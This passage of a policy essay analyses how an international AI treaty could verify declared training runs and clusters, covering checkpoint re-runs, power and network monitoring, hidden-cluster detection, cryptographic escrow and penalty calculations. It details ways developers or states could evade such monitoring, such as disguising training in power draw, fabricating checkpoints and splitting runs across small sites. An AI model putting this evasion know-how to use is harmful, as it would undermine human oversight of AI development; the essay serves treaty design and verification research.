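At the slower rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP after three years without reaching even the EU's threshold. At the faster rate, it could do so after four years with a run too small to report under MIRI's draft. In both cases, the developer could leave the run undeclared without breaking any rule.

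Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but many more developers would then have to report. If an hour on one chip costs $2, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, which few organisations can afford. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000, which many university departments could afford, and their reports would contain many innocent omissions.

A threshold based on ability would not go out of date in this way. A state might have to declare any model that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking skill, however little compute went into it. But nobody knows a model's score for certain until after at least some of the training, so the rule could not require an exact declaration in advance. Developers can also change the score by running the test differently, for example by giving the model less time. A verifier would need access to the model itself to prove such a declaration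 false.

Declaring clusters instead of training runs would give inspectors something they can see and count, but the minimum size for declaration would still need regular revision. If the compute required for a given model fell 13-fold in a year, a training run that had needed 10,000 chips would need about 770 of the same kind, and a list limited to clusters of more than 1,000 chips would miss it.

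## Checking AI declarations for undeclared training

Inspectors need ways to tell when a state's declaration of its AI clusters and training runs is false. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) imagine a system in which organisations report the large clusters they own and what they use them for. A state could mislead inspectors by misdescribing a declared use, running undeclared work on a declared cluster, or leaving a cluster out of its declaration.

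A state needs only one of these ways of cheating to work, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares imperfect checks to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. That works only if the checks cover the same kind of cheating, because extra power meters in a declared building don't help detect an undeclared one. A state could also split a forbidden training run across these methods, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit for each check, such as half the treaty limit.

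The technical checks are not ready for use between rival states. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort.

### Misdescribed training runs

The idea of checking chips against a developer's training records goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on, and the developer keeps a record of every training run. Inspectors collect snapshots from some chips and check that each belongs to a reported run. A snapshot that fits no reported run contradicts the declaration. Shavit also wanted governments to track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips outside the scheme.

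The weak point is that the chips have to record their work accurately while their owner controls the building they are in. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security features as mixed at best, since researchers with small budgets have broken those of leading companies. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

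Inspectors can repeat part of the training on their own chips instead of relying on the developer's. During a run, a developer saves successive copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. The inspectors choose a checkpoint at random, repeat the declared training steps with the declared data and code, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because of how chips round numbers. A large difference suggests that the developer used different data or code, or did more training, than it declared.

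Suppose a developer divides a run of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP into 1,000 segments and misdescribes 50 of them. By the sampling formula used for other declarations, inspectors who repeat 60 random segments have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 50. Repeating 60 segments would take 6% of the original compute, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could finish that in about 35 days.

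Few developers would hand their model and data to a rival government for this purpose. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, and the developer would control what information left the cluster, perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". They say such clusters still need to be built. They also warn that a developer might fabricate checkpoints it never computed, and that reliable tests for such forgeries still need to be developed.

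A developer could also refuse to provide its checkpoints. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, which would let a governing body act on the refusal itself, as the IAEA's board did with North Korea. But even a successful re-run confirms only the work the developer declared, and the same cluster may have trained something else on other days.

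### Accounting for a known cluster

To look for undeclared work, inspectors can compare what a cluster could have done with what its owner says it did. They estimate the cluster's capacity as:

capacity = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice). If the declared uses account for 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.1 × 10^25 is unexplained. That is more than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a single model, so the unexplained computation could include a whole training run large enough to need declaring.

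Whether the gap proves a breach depends on what the owner had to declare. If the owner had to account for all of the cluster's time, including idle time, the declaration is false or incomplete even though nobody has seen a model. If it had to declare only large training runs, it can reply that the chips spent the time answering customers' questions, which it did not have to report. Inspectors would then have to prove what the chips were doing.

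The owner can also dispute the estimate. Inspectors can count the chips and look up their peak speed, but utilisation is harder to establish. At about 26% utilisation instead of 40%, the declared uses would account for all the cluster's time. Re-running part of the declared work on the same type of chip would test that explanation. If the re-run reaches 40%, the declared work needed only about 58 days, and the owner has to account for the other 32.

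An imperfect estimate can still expose an omission. If inspectors know the capacity to within 20%, the cluster might have delivered as little as 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which still leaves 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained. That would show that the declaration was incomplete, but not that the missing work exceeded 10^25 FLOP. To show that, inspectors would have to know the capacity to within about 3%. If they know it only to within 40%, the cluster might have delivered 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the owner declared, so they could not show that any work was missing.

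### Measuring power and network traffic

The energy a chip uses per operation varies greatly with how it does the work, so the same electricity use can fit very different amounts of computing. This limits how much a power meter outside the owner's control can improve the estimate, even though every operation uses energy.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips. They then calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter could not rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's peak capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because chips perform more operations per second in simpler formats.

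At peak speed, the cluster in the example could do 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the A100 results applied to it, the meter could miss 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden work, about eight times the gap that the inspectors are trying to confirm. This worst case assumes the cheater has every advantage at once, which may be impossible in practice. But the researchers did construct a schedule that hid 0.41 of peak capacity, which would be 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP on this cluster.

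The fraction fell to 0.059 when the operator faced the most restrictions and inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions. In the example, that is 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to conceal a run of 10^25 FLOP. Power readings are therefore much more useful alongside re-running than alone.

A chip's power use over time can also show what kind of work it is doing. Training repeats a cycle of calculating and then updating the model's parameters. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, does not update them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Several research groups have since tested the idea.

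Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways and tested each disguise on a detector that had not been trained on it. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%. Because they designed the rule for that disguise, the 48% to 88% range is a better guide to how well the detector would work against a new one.

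The chip's owner can't edit the readings from Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor. Chips also report their own power use and temperature through software, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari that used those reports to classify chips' workloads with 98.2% accuracy. But an owner who controls the software can invent the reports or replay old ones.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a different approach that needs no examples of forbidden training. He recorded the electric current of a chip doing its declared work and used a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that he hid in inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

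At that false-alarm rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could reduce the number by responding only when many monitors raise an alarm together, since a large training run uses many chips at once. A more serious weakness is that the monitor depends on a clean recording of the declared work. Kimpson found that if the operator ran training during that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without giving any sign that it had failed. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

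A single meter for a whole building would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre whose power use rose and fell about once a second during training. The paper's method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the method caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a full day.

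In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If the same held for large models, a developer that needed 10^25 FLOP would have to use between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10^25, which would leave a larger gap in the compute accounts. The method detects a regular cycle, not training specifically, so other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger it. The 87% can't be taken as the detection rate in a real data centre, because every recording in the study was simulated.

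Network monitoring is less developed. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data, and Baker and colleagues suggest recording a random sample of that traffic to check whether it matches the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on data entering and leaving the cluster, to stop an owner from communicating secretly with its own machines. An owner who trained a hidden model would then struggle to get it out of the cluster unnoticed. Devices for monitoring traffic inside the cluster are left for later work to develop and test.

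### Hidden clusters

These measurements help only if inspectors know where the chips are. A state might leave a cluster off its list to protect the site from attack, and Iran says it has a similar fear about revealing its nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that risk but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

As with machine tools, inspectors can compare suppliers' sales records with the declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and that only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. With so few suppliers, inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, but chips sold before the treaty began are harder to trace, especially if someone has resold or smuggled them.

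Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI to estimate how many advanced AI chips might be unaccounted for. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Nothing suggests that anyone has secretly gathered a million chips, and many of the untraced chips may belong to small firms with nothing to hide.

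Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located buildings holding only 15% of the chips, though it was looking just for large sites, which are easy to spot. Its *Google Omaha*, for example, describes a data centre in Nebraska with computing power equal to about 199,000 H100 chips and 237 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers.

Data centres can be identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the images reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and an installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, whose software found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies with better images may do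 better.

Deliberate concealment raises the size of site that could go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart judge that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each, if it had the chips. That is one of their reasons for tracking chips instead of buildings.

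Even a correctly identified building may hold more or less computing power than it seems to. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's estimates of cooling capacity can be off by up to a factor of two. An error of that size is acceptable for finding a site but far too large for compute accounting.

A hidden site also has to stay secret long enough to complete a training run. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second, 5,000 chips would take 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 19 months to reach 10^26. A site with 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 in 29 days, so it might finish before inspectors asked about it.

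A developer could instead spread the work over many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines how inspectors in the United States might find sites with as few as 16 H100s. A site that size uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. Electricity companies already look for smaller loads than that. BC Hydro, a power company in British Columbia, used meter and grid data to find illegal cannabis farms that were stealing power, and cut the thefts by more than 80%.

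A small site on its own electricity meter would stand out, but one inside a large business might not. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American premises use enough electricity to conceal a site of 16 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over such sites would need about 130 of them to finish within two years. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in that time by visiting fewer than 3,000 randomly chosen premises a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, so the same chance would require about 24,000 visits a year. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so even that number is feasible for a large government.

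These estimates assume that every visit to a hidden site reveals it and that inspectors can trust the electricity data. The second assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company's site on its own territory. It fails when the government itself is hiding the site, because the government can alter the data. The government can also refuse the visits. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid.

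### People who know

The staff of a hidden cluster can give inspectors leads on where it is and what it is for, as defectors from a weapons programme can. Staff at a known cluster can expose a misdescribed training run or undeclared work. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple, because they need no new technology and other fields already use them. It is unclear how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

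The number of people who know about a hidden cluster matters a great deal if each decides independently whether to report it. Suppose each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 39% with 50 people and about 87% with 200. In reality their decisions are linked, because a government can select loyal staff, threaten all of them together, and tell most of them that the cluster is for weather research.

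Spreading a hidden cluster across many small sites makes each site less visible, but it can also require more people, who could report it. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs a technician to visit about once a year, so a network of 130 sites would keep at least one or two people busy full-time. Electricians and building staff might notice the equipment too.

### Proving that a cluster existed

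Suppose a witness leads inspectors to a warehouse with 1,000 H100s that a state left off its declaration. MIRI's draft agreement would require the state to declare a cluster of that size. The inspectors can count the chips, copy their serial numbers and ask the manufacturer when it sold them. If building records or old satellite images show that the cluster was running on the date the declaration covered, the inspectors have proved the declaration false.

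Proving what the cluster trained is much harder. At the same speed as before, 1,000 chips could have completed a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit, in about 29 days, but the owner may say that the chips were used for weather forecasting. Ordinary chips keep no lasting record of their work, and the owner can delete the logs. The model is a file, which someone could have copied to another country before the inspectors arrived. The methods for recognising training from power use don't help either, because nobody will have installed a sensor in an undeclared building.

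Very small clusters weaken this advantage. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a developer that secretly collects thousands of chips and divides them into groups below the reporting limit. If inspectors found one group, its owner could deny doing anything forbidden. The draft counts chips as a single cluster if they work together over a network, so the groups would still break the rule. But to prove it, inspectors would have to show that the chips had worked together, not just count them.

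## Working out whether a declaration duty deters undeclared training

Inspectors are more likely to prove that a state left a cluster off its declaration than to prove what the cluster trained. Whether this discourages a government from training a forbidden model depends on what the government would lose if inspectors proved only the omission.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a government is considering a secret training run that a treaty bans. Let G be the value of the run to the government, p the probability that inspectors prove the forbidden training, and S the government's loss from sanctions and other penalties if they do. If the treaty has no declaration duty, the expected loss is pS, and the run is worth attempting if G is larger than pS.

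Now add a duty to declare clusters and training runs, and let q be the probability that inspectors prove the declaration false. Inspectors who prove the undeclared training have also proved that the declaration was false, so q includes every case counted in p. In the other cases, which have probability q − p, they prove only the false declaration, and the government pays a different cost, D. The attempt then pays only if:

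G > pS + (q − p)D

This example uses G = 10, p = 5%, S = 100 and q = 30%. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are only illustrative, and the unit could be billions of dollars. Without the duty, the expected cost is 5% of 100, or 5, which is less than G, so the government gains from the attempt. If D is 40, the 25% chance (q − p) of incurring it raises the expected cost to 15, which is more than G. If D is only 2, the expected cost is 5.5, and the government still gains.

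In this example D has to be at least 20 to remove the profit. The size needed depends heavily on q:

| Chance of proving the declaration false (q) | Smallest D that removes the profit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 |
| 15% | 50 |
| 30% | 20 |
| 55% | 10 |

At 10%, leaving a cluster off the list would have to carry as heavy a penalty as the forbidden training. A treaty could move towards that figure over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail before other parts of enforcement as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

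The value of q also depends on how the government chooses to cheat. If inspectors would catch 60% of cheating at known clusters but only 10% at hidden ones, the government will use a hidden cluster, and its expected loss will be only 7 even with D at 40.

The calculation also assumes that other governments always impose the penalties. If they act only half the time, the expected penalty in the main example falls from 15 to 7.5, and the attempt becomes worthwhile again. They would have to act at least two-thirds of the time to deter it.

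*Against racing to AGI* (2025) states the general principle that agreements weaken the incentive for reckless development if breaking them leaves a party worse off than keeping them. Studies of AI verification have focused much more on the chances of detection than on the penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten leave penalties out of their analysis. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a serious violation, from sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes, but don't work out what the penalty should be for an omission alone.

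MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), comes closer. Its Executive Council could respond to any violation by requiring more monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. The council could also recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. The draft doesn't specify which response applies to an unlisted cluster.

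Protective Actions require credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The draft presumes that aim when a developer exceeds the training limits without permission, so nobody has to prove intent. But failing to register a cluster doesn't by itself trigger the presumption. If inspectors can't show what an unregistered cluster trained, the state might lose only the hardware. Confiscating 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost the state $30 million, which is too little to deter a government that expects a large gain.

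### Whether the duty adds anything

A declaration duty adds to deterrence even if inspectors would have found the hidden cluster 30% of the time without it. Without the duty, a government that says its secret cluster forecasts the weather has broken no rule that anyone can prove. Other governments might still punish it informally, for example by refusing to sell it chips. If that punishment would cost it 15, the expected cost of the attempt is 8.75, and the attempt is still worthwhile. A duty with a penalty of 40 raises the expected cost to 15.

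The duty may also improve detection, partly because it gives more people something definite to report. Baker and colleagues list staff who might know about an undeclared cluster, including construction workers, security guards, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. Many of them would not know what the cluster was training, but they could report the building, and the verifier could check whether it had been declared. The draft by Scher and colleagues protects people who report undeclared data centres or falsified declarations, and requires member states to offer them asylum.

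An omission can also lead inspectors to the forbidden training. Suppose the investigation that follows raises p from 5% to 10%. The expected penalty is then 10.4 even if D is only 2, so the attempt is no longer worth making. A small penalty for the omission can therefore be enough to deter the attempt if the omission triggers an investigation that might lead to the large penalty.

The government may refuse to cooperate with that inquiry. If the treaty defines refusal as a procedural violation, the government faces penalty D. The verifier could instead presume that refusal indicates a substantive violation, Baker and colleagues add, and the government would then face penalty S. This presumption is the stronger deterrent, but it is dangerous because a government with no forbidden weapons may still obstruct inspectors, as Iraq did. Treating refusal as a procedural breach, with a penalty that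 rises the longer it lasts, would put pressure on the government without declaring a substantive violation that nobody has proved.

A declaration duty can weaken deterrence if inspectors stop investigating once they have proved the omission. If p falls from 5% to 2% as a result and D is 10, the expected penalty is 4.8, slightly less than the 5 the government would have faced without the duty.

### When the gain comes before detection

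The inequality includes all of G even when inspectors catch the government, which is realistic if the government finishes the run and keeps the model. If inspectors stopped the run whenever they found the cluster, the government would keep the gain only 70% of the time. Its expected gain would fall to 7, and a D of 8 would be enough to deter it, instead of 20.

At a known cluster, inspectors might be able to delay a government's gain from undeclared training. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would encrypt a finished model with two keys, one held by the developer and one by the verifier. The developer couldn't use the model until the verifier had completed its checks and released its key. A company that had spent $140 million on a training run would have a strong reason to answer the verifier's questions quickly. A hidden cluster wouldn't have this hardware, so inspectors would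 have to find the cluster before the government benefited from the model.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time there might be to discover cheating. In the model, a leading country and a rival six months behind agree to pause AI development. If the rival secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up. The leader can punish the rival only by restarting its own programme, if it discovers the cheating in time.

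The example gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the pause, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery within the 12 months reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. Monitoring at that level would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme. It still deters a government that weighs the odds, because discovery cuts its payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. But a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time.

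To cut that success rate to 10%, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, this would cost each country about 5.2, but each gains only 1.5 from cooperating. A treaty that makes cheating unprofitable can therefore be worth its monitoring costs even when making cheating nearly impossible would be too expensive. Making cheating unprofitable may be enough if the banned activity is harmful but survivable, but it is much less reassuring if a single secret model could cause a catastrophe.

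The time available also shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep acquiring chips. In the model, the rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Shorter times require more intensive monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months. Both dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but in any pause during which compute keeps growing, the time available would shrink and monitoring would have to intensify.

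An update schedule for declarations that works at first may therefore become too slow. MIRI's draft requires each state to update its register of clusters at least every 90 days. If the rival needs only 5.7 months to catch up, waiting for the next register could take about half of that time. The duty would help more if proof of an unlisted cluster were enough to let the other country restart, since inspectors could probably obtain that proof sooner than proof of training.

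Some gains may be too large for any penalty to offset. If G were 1,000 in the original example, D would have to be 3,980, and a government with a decisive military advantage might refuse to accept the penalty. The better approach is then to reduce G. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much breaking each one first would improve a country's chance of winning the race. Limits on the total number of chips could reduce that advantage, because a cheater would have fewer chips to divert.

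### Refusing to join, or declaring vaguely

A heavy penalty deters only states that have accepted it. In Gan's model, each country joins only if monitoring costs it less than it gains from the pause, and if the cost of monitoring doubles, no agreement forms. That cost includes only the resources spent on monitoring, but governments would also worry about exposing military and commercial secrets, which Harack and colleagues call the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

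The best answer is to make membership valuable. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to states outside the treaty. That is a strong incentive for a country that imports its chips, but a weaker one for China, which is building its own chip industry. The ban on sales to outsiders would also have little effect unless the United States helped to enforce it.

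A state might instead join and declare as little as possible. The draft makes this difficult by requiring a register within 120 days that lists the location, type and number of chips in each cluster, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. Anyone reading a register that listed a city instead of a building could see that it was incomplete, without having to find a hidden cluster.

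The draft's inspection procedure makes evasion easier for a powerful state. A member must explain a suspicious situation within five days of a complaint, but a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, requires consensus in the Executive Council. The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. For those two countries, q would depend largely on what the other's intelligence services could prove.

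### The list as a target

A government that fears attack may not declare its most important cluster. MIRI's draft gives it some reason for that fear, because Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in declared facilities, which are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable.

North Korea raised the same problem in talks over its nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete declaration, and North Korea didn't want to hand over a target list. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that a state commit to a full list at the start but reveal it one site at a time.

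The method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the text or, in practice, find a second text that produces the same code. The state divides its map into squares and writes an entry for each one, describing the site there or recording that there is none. It adds a random number to each entry, so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents, and hashes the result. It then hashes the codes together in pairs, repeats this with the new codes until one remains, and publishes only that code.

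Dividing North Korea into squares about a mile across would give 151,200 entries, of which perhaps 100 to 200 would contain a site. If inspectors suspect a place, they ask the state to reveal the entry for that square. The state can prove what it wrote without revealing any other entry, but it can't change the entry without changing the published code. If the site is on the list, inspectors can visit it later. If it isn't, Philippe and colleagues would require a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there.

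The idea dates back to at least 1990, when the physicist Richard Garwin proposed similar commitments for declaring NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

For AI clusters, the escrow would prevent a government from claiming after a discovery that it had meant to declare the site. It would do less to stop training in the meantime, because inspectors can't monitor a cluster whose location is still sealed, and a large cluster could finish a training run within weeks. A square a mile across could also contain hundreds of city buildings, so the map would need much smaller squares. The escrow therefore suits the first weeks of a treaty, when states don't yet trust one another, better than the years of monitoring that follow.

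A published location doesn't by itself help anyone steal a model. Theft is a greater risk once inspectors enter the building, so the treaty would also need to control what they can see and take away.

### Honest mistakes

Suppose a country declares 200 sites and makes an honest mistake about 5% of them each year. Inspectors who check every site will find 10 innocent discrepancies a year. If the country also has one hidden cluster and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding it, only about 3% of the false entries and omissions they find will come from deliberate evasion. If they were certain to find the cluster, that share would still be only one in 11.

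Honest mistakes would be easy to make under MIRI's draft, which counts a broken chip as working until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction. A technician who throws away a failed circuit board could therefore make the register false. Automatic checks would raise false alarms too. Harack and colleagues point out that AI chips often fail, so losing contact with one isn't reliable evidence of tampering.

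The draft's low threshold of 16 chips would make the problem larger. A country with 2,000 declared clusters and the same error rate would produce 100 innocent discrepancies a year, but the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Inspectors would need to settle most cases by letter or during routine visits.

These numbers rule out a large automatic penalty. If every false entry carried a penalty of 40, the honest country with 200 sites would incur 400 a year, 40 times what the cheater in the example hopes to gain, so the honest country would be foolish to join.

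Punishing honest mistakes also weakens deterrence, because a threat works only if cheating makes punishment more likely. Suppose a country pays D at most once, and an honest government has a 50% chance of paying it for some innocent error. Its expected penalty is 20. If it cheats, the figure rises to 29, made up of:

- 5 for the chance that inspectors prove the forbidden training;
- 10 for the chance that they prove only the hidden cluster;
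- 14 for innocent errors in the 70% of cases where they miss the cheating.

Cheating therefore adds only 9 to the government's expected penalty, which is less than the gain of 10. The penalty deterred cheating when honest states were safe from it, but it no longer does. Researchers allow for the same problem in inspection games, which are mathematical models of a contest between an inspector and a possible violator. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes models with one probability for a false alarm and another for missing a real violation.

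A correction window would remove many of the innocent cases. If owners check their records before each quarterly register, they might correct eight of the 10 before inspectors ask about them. The window would help the evader little, because using it would mean revealing the hidden cluster.

D should then depend on what the state left out. About 80 chips could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft within a year. An honest owner may miscount a few chips but is unlikely to forget 80 in one place. A treaty could impose a small penalty for minor errors and reserve the penalty of 40 for omissions of more than about 80 chips, or for cases where someone moved equipment or falsified records after inspectors asked about it.

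A government might respond by hiding several clusters of 70 chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability, to deter anyone from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. A simpler rule would be to add up all the chips a state had omitted over the past few years. The total would include honest errors, so any limit on it would have to allow for them.

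Baker and colleagues' appendix on ambiguous findings lists five responses, the last of which is partial penalties. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then concentrate its inspections on the suspicious site or organisation. If doubts remained, it could seek more intrusive access, such as permission for people to examine material that normally only automated programs would check. In an extreme case, it could demand that the state switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.

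The early steps make sense when most discrepancies are innocent, because they are cheap and most honest owners can answer them. A shutdown is much more expensive. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, shutting down 10,000 chips for 30 days costs $14.4 million, and doing that for all 10 innocent discrepancies would cost $144 million a year.

Settling the procedure in advance also helps. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds that an inspector does better by committing to an inspection plan beforehand. A government that knows what each step will involve, and what happens if it refuses, has less reason to hope it can talk its way out of the consequences after a discovery.

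### Companies and their directors

The inequality also applies to a company considering hiding a training run from its own government. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a maximum EU fine of €600 million. If the chance of discovery is 30%, its expected loss is €180 million, which would deter a run worth €100 million but not one worth €500 million. At the same chance of discovery, a penalty the size of California's $1 million maximum would add only $300,000 to the expected cost of hiding the run.

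The law can also punish the people who make the decision. Suppose the hidden run would earn the company's director a bonus of $5 million, and the director would give up $50 million to avoid prison. The run is not worth the risk to the director if the chance of conviction is above 10%, however much the company stands to gain. Prosecutors would normally have to prove that the director knew the declaration was false, which makes conviction less likely than a fine for the company. Requiring a named director to check and sign the declaration would make it harder for that director to claim ignorance. The United States did something similar for company accounts in 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made it a crime for executives to certify a financial report they knew to be false.

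Scher and colleagues would require each member state to penalise researchers and organisations that carry out prohibited research. A treaty could require the same for false declarations, which would work where a government wants to catch its companies. Officials who hide a cluster on their government's orders have little to fear from its courts, and are more likely to go to prison for revealing the cluster than for hiding it. Other countries can ban them from travelling or freeze their foreign assets, but this matters only to officials who travel or keep money abroad.

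A government caught with a hidden cluster on its territory may blame a company. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to decide who was responsible. The host government can usually detect a violation sooner than an international verifier, so the treaty could require it to report what it finds. A government that reports the company has probably not been helping to hide the cluster, but one that fails to report a cluster it should have known about may be complicit. The inference of complicity would be reasonable for a site with 10,000 chips that uses as much electricity as a small town, but weak for 16 chips in the back room of an office.
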